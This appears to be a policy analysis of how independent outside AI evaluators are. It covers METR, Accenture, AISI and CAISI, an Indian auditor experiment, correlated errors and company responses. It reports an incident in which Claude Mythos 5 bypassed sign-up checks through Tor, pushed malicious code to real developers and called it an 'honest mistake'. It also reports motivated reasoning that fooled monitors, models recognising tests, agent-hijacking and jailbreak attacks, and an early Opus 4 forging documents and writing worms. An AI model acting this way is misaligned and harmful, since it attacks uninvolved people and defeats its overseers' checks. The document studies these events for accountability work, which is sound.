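The critics describe two opposite biases. Evaluators with friends at a company may be too lenient towards it, while those who already fear an AI catastrophe may see danger everywhere. That fear does not give them an interest in the developer in the sense used here. Still, METR's donors presumably care about the risk of losing control of AI, and alarming findings might help METR raise money.

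METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's mid-July models were all fairly reassuring, so its record doesn't suggest that it exaggerates risks much. A critic could cite the same findings as evidence of leniency, but they can't settle the question, because one would expect them whether METR was too lenient or the models were fairly safe.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. They are right, since someone who has just left Anthropic knows which systems to ask about and which answers sound evasive. But the shortage of experts explains the conflicts of interest without removing them. An evaluator could keep new recruits away from reviews of their former employer for a year or two, but this would strain an organisation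 of 35 people and might exclude the person who knows the most.

Another option is to look outside the field. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI for clients, and a former Trump adviser's proposal to bring in the programmer John Carmack. Anthropic has also gone outside the field by hiring a consulting firm.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

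Accenture has almost the opposite problems from METR. Faculty, its specialist AI business, leads its work at Anthropic, which includes attacking models to find their faults, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion. That money isn't Accenture's fee, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear how much of Anthropic's share will go to Accenture.

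Accenture was already a customer of Anthropic, and Stanciuc reports that it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could make Accenture's clients nervous about systems it had recommended or installed.

These ties don't all favour leniency. As a large customer, Accenture has its own reasons to want to know about the product's faults, and Anthropic would not want to lose its business by treating its evaluators badly. Accenture could also survive losing this contract, a loss that might matter much more to Faculty. Most of Accenture's staff have never worked in AI safety, so they probably have fewer close friendships with Anthropic's researchers than METR's staff do.

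A month after the announcement, Anthropic published criteria under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably isn't financially dependent on Anthropic in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether it is operationally dependent, since many of its programmers presumably use Anthropic's product daily. Accenture appears to fail the stricter condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which rules out other significant business between evaluator and developer.

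Payment is less of a concern with METR, while Accenture probably has fewer friendships at Anthropic and could more easily stop working with it. Anthropic can end its arrangement with either of them. Accenture's position seems more worrying because Anthropic, which it evaluates, pays it and supplies tools that it uses and may recommend to clients. METR has at least published enough reviews for readers to look for signs of leniency.

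An experiment in a very different industry in India is good evidence that Anthropic is right to prefer pooled or government funding over paying its evaluator directly.

### An experiment with factory auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the pollution. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

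Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try something else. Their sample was 473 factories in two industrial regions, and they randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

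- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept this auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the "backchecks".
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

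The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges measure pollution at a sample of those factories, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and measured pollution under both systems.

| | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
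| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Reports of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backchecks of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, while the backchecks found 59% of them above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them, as the remaining cluster of reports just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) suggests. An invented number in that range attracts little attention.

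Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firms shaded their reports under the old system but were more truthful, and reported more pollution, at factories that could no longer choose or pay them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from recruiting more honest auditors. This result is a reason to look at AI evaluators' incentives as well as their good character, which their defenders often cite, probably with justification.

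About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which was lenient with small violations but often threatened the worst polluters with closure or had their electricity cut off.

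Because the researchers introduced the new system as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might have started to collude with the auditors.

### What could work with only a few evaluators

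Gujarat's experiment drew on about 40 audit firms doing much the same job. The frontier AI field has far fewer evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a small group of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, along with a few government agencies.

Central payment would carry over to AI most easily. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their size, and someone else could decide what to pay for. This works even with a single evaluator. But Duflo and colleagues warn that if auditors are paid from a central pool but not assigned, factories could still shop for a lenient one. Payment alone also would not end an evaluator's dependence on developers. METR's salaries already come from other sources, and it still needs the developers' goodwill.

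Random assignment is harder, and it is impossible if only one organisation can do a certain kind of test. With three or four, it is possible, but the developer would keep dealing with the same people. The Indian system's rule that a factory had to accept its auditor may be more useful. An AI company could likewise have to keep an evaluator for a fixed term of several years, whatever the evaluator finds. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as embedded evaluators certainly do.

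Current rules mostly leave the old arrangement in place, since developers hire their own auditors under both the Illinois law and the White House accord. Illinois sets good limits on financial ties, but Gujarat also had good rules, and they did little while factories could take their business to other auditors. Auditors may behave better in a market with only a few well-known firms, since each has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this in principle, but add that recent American experience, including the failures of the credit rating agencies, suggests that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

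Backchecks could work for automated tests if the company kept the exact checkpoint and a second team reran a sample of the tests, but the 20% rate would need to be higher. If an Indian auditor filed ten false readings, there was an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the colleges would recheck at least one. METR did six evaluations in partnership with developers in 2025. If one of those had been misleading, a 20% rate would have left an 80% chance that nobody rechecked it. With so few evaluations, a second team should probably check them all.

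Finding that second team is hard. Gujarat's engineering colleges had auditing experience and did not compete for the same factories. The UK AI Security Institute has the skill to check METR's work, but it is one of METR's donors.

Bonuses for accuracy are the least promising part for now. The colleges could measure what came out of a factory's chimney or pipe, so the researchers could check each report against something close to the truth. Nobody has a similar measurement of whether a model would deceive its developer. A bonus would therefore have to reward evaluators for agreeing with a second team, and two teams using the same methods can agree because both missed the same thing.

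## Whether outsiders catch what insiders miss

An evaluator with nothing to gain from a clean result has independence of interest. Independence of error means being unlikely to miss what the developer's own team misses, and an evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other. An honest university team that takes no money from AI companies may still use the developer's test suite and assumptions about how a dangerous model would behave, in which case it will probably miss whatever the developer missed. A rival company has an obvious interest in the result, but its tests may find faults that the developer's tests can't.

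Better incentives, like those in the Gujarat experiment, would not prevent mistakes of this kind. AI evaluators also need methods that fail in different cases from the developer's.

### What a second tester adds

Suppose the company's team and an outside team each miss a certain flaw with probability q. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability q². If the misses are related, the chance also depends on their correlation, r. This is the amount by which the chance of a double miss exceeds q², divided by the most it could exceed it, which is q − q², or q(1 − q). Rearranging gives

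P(both miss) = q² + r·q(1 − q).

With q = 0.2, the results are:

| Correlation r | Chance that both miss | Share of the company's misses that the outsider catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If a company and an outside tester each miss 20% of flaws, the benefit of adding the outsider depends on r, the correlation between their misses. At r = 1, the outsider is just as skilled as at r = 0 but finds nothing new, because it misses the same flaws as the company. At r = 0.5, they both miss the same 12% of flaws. A less skilled outsider can be more useful if its misses are unrelated to the company's. Even if it misses half of all flaws, the share that both miss falls to 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

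Adding more outsiders helps little if they all share the same weakness. For example, the correlation between two teams' misses would be r = 0.5 if the tools everybody uses couldn't detect one flaw in nine and each team independently missed a tenth of the others. Two teams together would then miss 12% of flaws. A third team would reduce this to 11.2%, and adding more teams could never reduce it below 11.1%.

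The correlation between the two teams' misses can also be negative, if the outsider concentrates on what the company neglected. If each team has a q = 0.2 chance of missing a flaw, the correlation can fall as low as −0.25, which means at least one team always finds the flaw. Outsiders can only target what the company neglected if it tells them what it has already tested and how.

Measuring r for real evaluators would require a list of a model's flaws that included those everyone had missed. The best available substitute is to look for factors that could make two teams miss the same flaws.

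### Why two teams miss the same flaw

Of the reasons outsiders might miss what insiders miss, shared software is the easiest to document. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an auditing tool that anyone can use. An AI model called the auditor simulates a scenario, including the replies of tools and people, and the model under test responds. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI built its tests for sabotage by Claude models on Petri and found no confirmed sabotage. AISI acknowledged that its method might miss a model that sabotages only when it is confident of success. If Anthropic tests for sabotage with similar simulations, it could miss the same model.

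Sharing a tool saves a small institute months of work and lets other people inspect the software for faults. AISI also uses its own modified version. But two clean results from versions of the same tool are weaker evidence than two from tools that different people designed separately.

Evaluators also use AI models to find misbehaviour in transcripts, which causes a similar problem, and sometimes the grader comes from the company under review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer. It was also higher for more accurate models, so replacing a weak grader with a better one may make its errors more like those of other good models.

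Using another company's model as the grader should therefore help, but it won't remove the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found shared errors among AI judges in 73 alternative panels that varied the developer, model family and prompt style. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are known to overlap, but no fixed rule worked best in every case it considered. People still need to read some transcripts themselves, including ones the grader marked harmless.

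Outsiders can also miss incidents when a company gives them incomplete data. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A reviewer who received only the original set would also have missed the fourth incident.

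In this case, Anthropic discovered its mistake while preparing evidence for an outsider, before the outsider had found anything. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found no other cases as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, whose environment was connected to the internet by mistake while Claude was told that it was not. Outsiders can therefore introduce errors that the company's staff fail to notice.

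Shared training and careers are harder to trace, though the field is small enough that the links are visible. Kai Fronsdal is the first author of the paper that introduced Petri and a co-author of AISI's study of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside software projects. It makes sense to involve someone who knows the tool, and the overlap doesn't show that either team made a mistake. But people who learned the work together may find the same scenarios realistic and the same results reassuring.

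Models that recognise tests may be the most serious cause of shared errors, because the fault lies in the model, which both teams test. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, the company and the outsider can design their tests separately and still get the same false result. For flaws masked in this way, r could be close to 1.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can catch. While reviewing the company's 2025 sabotage report, METR sent written follow-up questions and interviewed staff. METR says this helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor. Anthropic's staff had all the facts, but apparently nobody had put them together before METR asked.

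#### A missing answer counted as a "no"

METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a question, 6% of the sample, as a negative answer in the 16-person staff survey behind the company's February 2026 report on automated research. METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

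The miscounted answer was a clerical error that any careful reader with the data could have caught. METR's objection to the reasoning mattered more. Anthropic's argument concerned a model that could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before that point. Later in the year, their disagreement was mainly about this possibility.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low, but the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found Anthropic's case inadequate. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It also relied on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

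Independence of error should allow a reviewer to reject an argument and still endorse its conclusion. METR had measurements that did not depend on Anthropic's survey, so it could find the survey worthless and still have grounds for a view. If METR had only checked Anthropic's reasoning, it could have concluded only that the company had failed to prove its case.

#### What the sabotage review could not see

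METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or other people's. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment. METR inferred that other such behaviour might also have gone undetected.

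In this case METR, an outside evaluator, noticed things that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, though none was severe. According to METR (2026), the public evidence for its review included Anthropic's report and system card, METR's own measurement of the model's time horizon, and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. METR had not collected the time-horizon data for this review, but the data informed its impression of how often recent Claude models cheat.

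METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable, but neither METR nor Anthropic then knew about the fourth incident that Anthropic found in August. In that incident, which took place in January, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system.

The incident doesn't refute METR's conclusion, since it happened in a test rather than in public use, and the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. But METR could hardly have found out about it, because the record was in Anthropic's transcripts and no one had read it. An outsider who counts the absence of known incidents as evidence is relying on the developer's ability to notice them.

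#### Had the threshold been crossed?

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the public version described AI as significantly speeding up research at the company, but not yet doubling its speed. METR, which saw a private version and a large amount of other internal data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Someone who read only the public version would probably have thought the company was further from that threshold.

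Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes how Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Two conditions must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

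In its IPO filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Cotra concluded that the company had probably met it already. She had not worked on her METR colleagues' assessment or seen the unredacted text.

The numerical disagreement may be small. A speedup of 1.8 would count as "not yet twice as fast", and METR's uncertainty about the true figure easily covers both 1.8 and 2. But near a threshold, a small difference in judgement can decide whether the company has to act, so it is useful to have the opinion of someone who wouldn't have to act.

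METR seems to have started with an outlook fairly similar to Anthropic's. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If he is right, METR changed its mind because of what it saw inside the company. An outsider with the same expectations as the insiders can still correct them if it sees the data and is willing to draw a different conclusion.

In their October review of misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues had less chance of catching what insiders had missed, because their only source for the facts was Anthropic's own report.

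### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It ran seven models on them 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. AISI's *Incident Report* recounts that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in use since June, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

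In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to reach its target by the permitted routes. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, explains that the model searched GitHub for a project that it believed the machine downloaded software from. The project it chose belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

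Mythos 5 used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get round GitHub's sign-up checks. It then submitted malicious code to the project. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model posted reassuring comments from a fake account, called the problem an "honest mistake", and tried to add the code again while appearing to have fixed it. Nobody approved the change. In another part of the incident, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

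AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. In some runs, AISI's own instructions wrongly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, which made the task nearly impossible within the rules. That error can't explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

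No one was watching the agents as they worked. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped everything within about an hour. If Mythos 5 had not used Tor, the attack might have gone on longer.

This hardly counts as an outsider finding what insiders could not. One of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed two days later also involved Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code during a different test. Both organisations had given the model an opportunity to attack strangers, and neither had monitoring that stopped it at the time. Anthropic took about seven months to find the incident from January, and AISI found its own more quickly.

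### Two analyses of one incident

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. They agreed that the behaviour was serious, that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they compared, and that newer models attacked much less often. Constantin reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as "personas", so AISI wanted to know whether the model had honestly mistaken them for part of the exercise. On long tasks, the software periodically has a model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside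 the test. They either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. A tester who only questioned the model would have concluded that it understood the limits, and would not have seen it ignore them while working. Questioning a model and watching it work miss different things, which is a good reason to do both.

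The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it cited a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as evidence that AISI had planted an AI agent there, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that would let the model continue. They called this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task.

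This kind of reasoning could also mislead an AI monitor. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A second evaluator that relies on the same reasoning may make the same mistake.

#### How independent were they?

AISI next tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. When a model did not try, the researchers looked for the reason in its chain of thought.

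| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
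| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 8% figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model often ran out of room to work before the test ended. Astra might behave differently on the real internet, since its output described its tools' results as fabricated in 89% of runs. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it predicted that the attack would fail (see the last column), so its result might have been different with an easier target.

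AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why the newer Claude models did better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thought improved alignment training might have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models had recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. AISI's caution seems right, since the models that looked safest were also the most likely to suspect a test.

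AISI published a less flattering explanation for Anthropic's improvement, which is a good sign of independence of interest. Its independence of error was weaker because it used its version of Anthropic's Petri, with Anthropic's Opus 5 as the auditor and the grader of every transcript. Opus 5 was also one of the eight models under test. Other recent Claude models might more easily recognise scenarios run by Opus 5 as tests, which could account for some of their good behaviour.

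On 23 October, AISI (2026) described Anthropic's analysis as independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues write in the full investigation that the two groups worked closely and discussed their findings. Anthropic had already suggested motivated reasoning in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI's matching diagnosis in October is useful support because AISI ran its own experiments, but it is weaker evidence than the same diagnosis from people who had not heard of Anthropic's.

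The shared tools cast less doubt on the finding that Mythos 5 attacked so often. Opus 5 did not hide the failings of another Claude model, and the original incident happened on the real internet, where people witnessed it. A low attack rate is harder to trust, because it could mean that the model behaved well, that it recognised the test, or that the grader missed something.

Anthropic is better placed than AISI to find out what its training changed. AISI worked mainly from the models' behaviour and chains of thought, and acknowledged that it knew too little about the training to give a confident explanation. Anthropic could suppress the newer models' internal representations of being tested, as it did with Mythos Preview, and see whether the attacks return.

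AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for a third analysis. METR could reduce the overlap with the first two by having people read a random sample before they see the earlier conclusions, and by using a grader from a company other than Anthropic. OpenAI's models would be an awkward choice because GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions.

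## What companies and governments do with outside findings

A finding from an outside evaluator improves safety only if someone acts on it. Developers and governments can respond in four ways. The developer can fix the fault, for example by retraining the model or closing a gap in its safeguards. It can delay a release or restrict access to a model, and a government with the legal power can force it to, as the US Commerce Department did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The developer can also change what it says about a model without changing the model itself. Finally, lawmakers can change the law.

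The right response depends on the finding. The problems METR found in Anthropic's risk reports were mostly weak arguments, which Anthropic can fix by making a better argument or stating its conclusion less confidently. But if an evaluator finds that a model helps people make weapons, a more candid system card won't stop the model from doing so.

### What happened after 179 serious findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt to find out how often anyone acts on outside findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

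Most of these findings didn't call for a response from any particular company. Casper and his co-authors kept a finding only if it was adverse, rested on empirical evidence and concerned an identifiable model or developer. It also had to describe something that might be a credible safety hazard according to the developers' own published safety frameworks. These criteria would exclude a test that a model failed harmlessly or a general argument that AI agents are hard to monitor. Using the developers' frameworks was sensible, because a company can hardly object that it doesn't recognise the hazard.

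That left 211 findings, of which 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a response from the company. They counted a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to have documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

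| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Of the 211, findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Of the 179, findings without a specific, proportionate and documented company response | 154 (86%) |
| Of the 211, findings with documented policy uptake | 40 (19%) |
| Of the 40, cases of binding action | 1 |

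Under this definition, only fixes and restrictions count as company responses. If a company withdrew a reassuring claim after reading an outside report, that would be useful, but the finding would stay among the 154 because the claim is not a safeguard.

The figures for governments are also low, but this is less surprising, because lawmakers rarely change the law over one test result, and a good law might draw on dozens of findings without citing any. The American proposals to let a regulator block dangerous models have not become law. Until governments have such powers, most of what they do with a finding will be non-binding.

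### What the 86% can't tell us

The Belfer Center study concludes that there is limited public evidence of companies consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. Its data support that conclusion, but they do not show that AI companies ignore 86% of serious warnings.

Suppose a university team reports that a model's safeguards fail against a certain trick. The company might promptly fix the fault without telling anyone, announce better safeguards without mentioning the university, have already fixed the fault before the report came out, or do nothing. Each of these cases would be counted among the 154.

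If x is the share of those 154 findings that companies dealt with quietly, and the other 25 responses were real, then companies acted on

(25 + 154x) / 179

of the serious findings. That is 14% if they quietly dealt with none, 57% if they dealt with half and 91% if they dealt with nine in ten. The study is compatible with any of these, so it measures how far companies account for their actions in public and says little about how often they act.

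Contracts make some fixes very hard to see. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Under these agreements, the output of a non-public model is confidential, and so is any work that assessors produce by using one. A "non-public model" includes any version that OpenAI hasn't released by the date the assessor wants to publish. If an assessor finds a fault in an early version and OpenAI corrects it before the launch, the early version never becomes public, so the assessor still needs OpenAI's written permission to describe the fault. The same clause could hide a warning that OpenAI ignored, though other people might find the fault once the model was released.

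Companies sometimes fix problems that outsiders find before the findings are published. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, 16 outside researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent before its release in July 2025. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI deployed fixes before the launch. OpenAI disclosed this in its own system card, whereas the Belfer sample consists of reports by institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.

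Timing and technology probably also inflate the 86%. A company had less than four months to respond to a finding from August 2026 before the study came out. If a finding concerns a model whose weights are already online, the developer can't fix the copies people have downloaded and can at best train the next model differently.

On the other hand, the figure could overstate how well companies respond to outside findings. A company can document a specific mitigation and credit the outsider even if the safeguard doesn't work, and someone would have to test it again to find out.

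Casper and his co-authors also have a good reason for requiring a public record. Companies ask the public to believe that outside testing makes their models safer, but people can't give them credit for fixes they never hear about. A company may need to keep a fault secret until it is fixed, and for longer if describing it would help someone make a weapon. It could publish a short note about most other faults once they are fixed.

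#### How to tell quiet action from inaction

The simplest way to check whether a company has fixed a reported fault would be to repeat the original tests on the version now on sale. If an attack still works, the company hasn't fixed the fault. If the attack fails, the company may have responded to the finding, or it may have removed the fault by accident when it replaced the model for other reasons.

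A researcher would need the company's internal records to tell those two cases apart. The useful entries would show when the company received the finding, whether its staff had already logged the same problem, what they changed, and when. Evaluators could check part of this against their own files, since they know when they reported a fault and how the company replied.

Tracing a random sample of 50 of the 154 findings would be enough to estimate, to within about 11 percentage points, the share that companies had quietly fixed. Companies could show the records to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor could publish only the totals, which would not help competitors. If most of the 154 turned out to be quiet fixes, the companies would look much better than they do now, so it is a little surprising that none has offered its records.

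### The faults that CAISI and AISI reported in 2025

The best evidence that companies do act on outside findings comes from the two government institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

In July of that year, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser, run commands and reach a user's files in services such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

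CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's product were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. Then it combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

In this case the outsider clearly caused the change. OpenAI's own testing had missed the vulnerabilities, the product was already in use, and the fix came straight after the report. The account comes from OpenAI and shows the company reacting quickly, so OpenAI had a reason to publish this example and perhaps not others. But publishing it also meant admitting that a government team had broken through the company's defences, and CAISI could have contradicted the account.

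In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI let AISI test prototypes of these protections, switch off some to examine others separately, and read the chain of thought of the models that monitor users. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

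AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of the classifiers that detect dangerous content. One group of faults had let malicious content pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed its product configuration to close those gaps. It also improved its monitoring by testing it against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found.

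OpenAI writes that it "triaged" the reports, or sorted them by urgency, but doesn't say how many led to a fix. AISI judged that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

AISI caused at least some of these changes, since OpenAI was responding to particular attacks. It is harder to say how much the changes protected the public. AISI could see how the safeguards worked and tested them with OpenAI's system for banning users turned off, so it found some faults that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and its own staff or another partner might have found some of the same faults later.

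Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both institutes. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic credits their findings with helping it strengthen the system. It is difficult to tell how much of the improvement was due to the institutes, because Anthropic was still developing the classifiers and would presumably have kept improving them anyway.

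Both institutes can do this work well without publishing their findings. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as a way to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help developers secure their systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes CAISI's task as working with developers to protect American businesses from security risks. A private vulnerability report serves all of these purposes, and the public hears about it only if the company or the institute later writes about it. So the kind of outside finding that companies seem readiest to act on may also be the least likely to appear in the Belfer data.

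These faults were also easy to act on. Each was a specific attack that OpenAI's engineers could reproduce, and fixing it took little effort and made the product better. A finding that a model deceives people is harder to act on, because nobody may know how to train the deception out, and waiting for a fix could put a company months behind a competitor.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming in 2025, and Anthropic published the result in the model's system card. Apollo found that this version deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but advised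 Anthropic not to deploy the early version, either inside the company or outside it.

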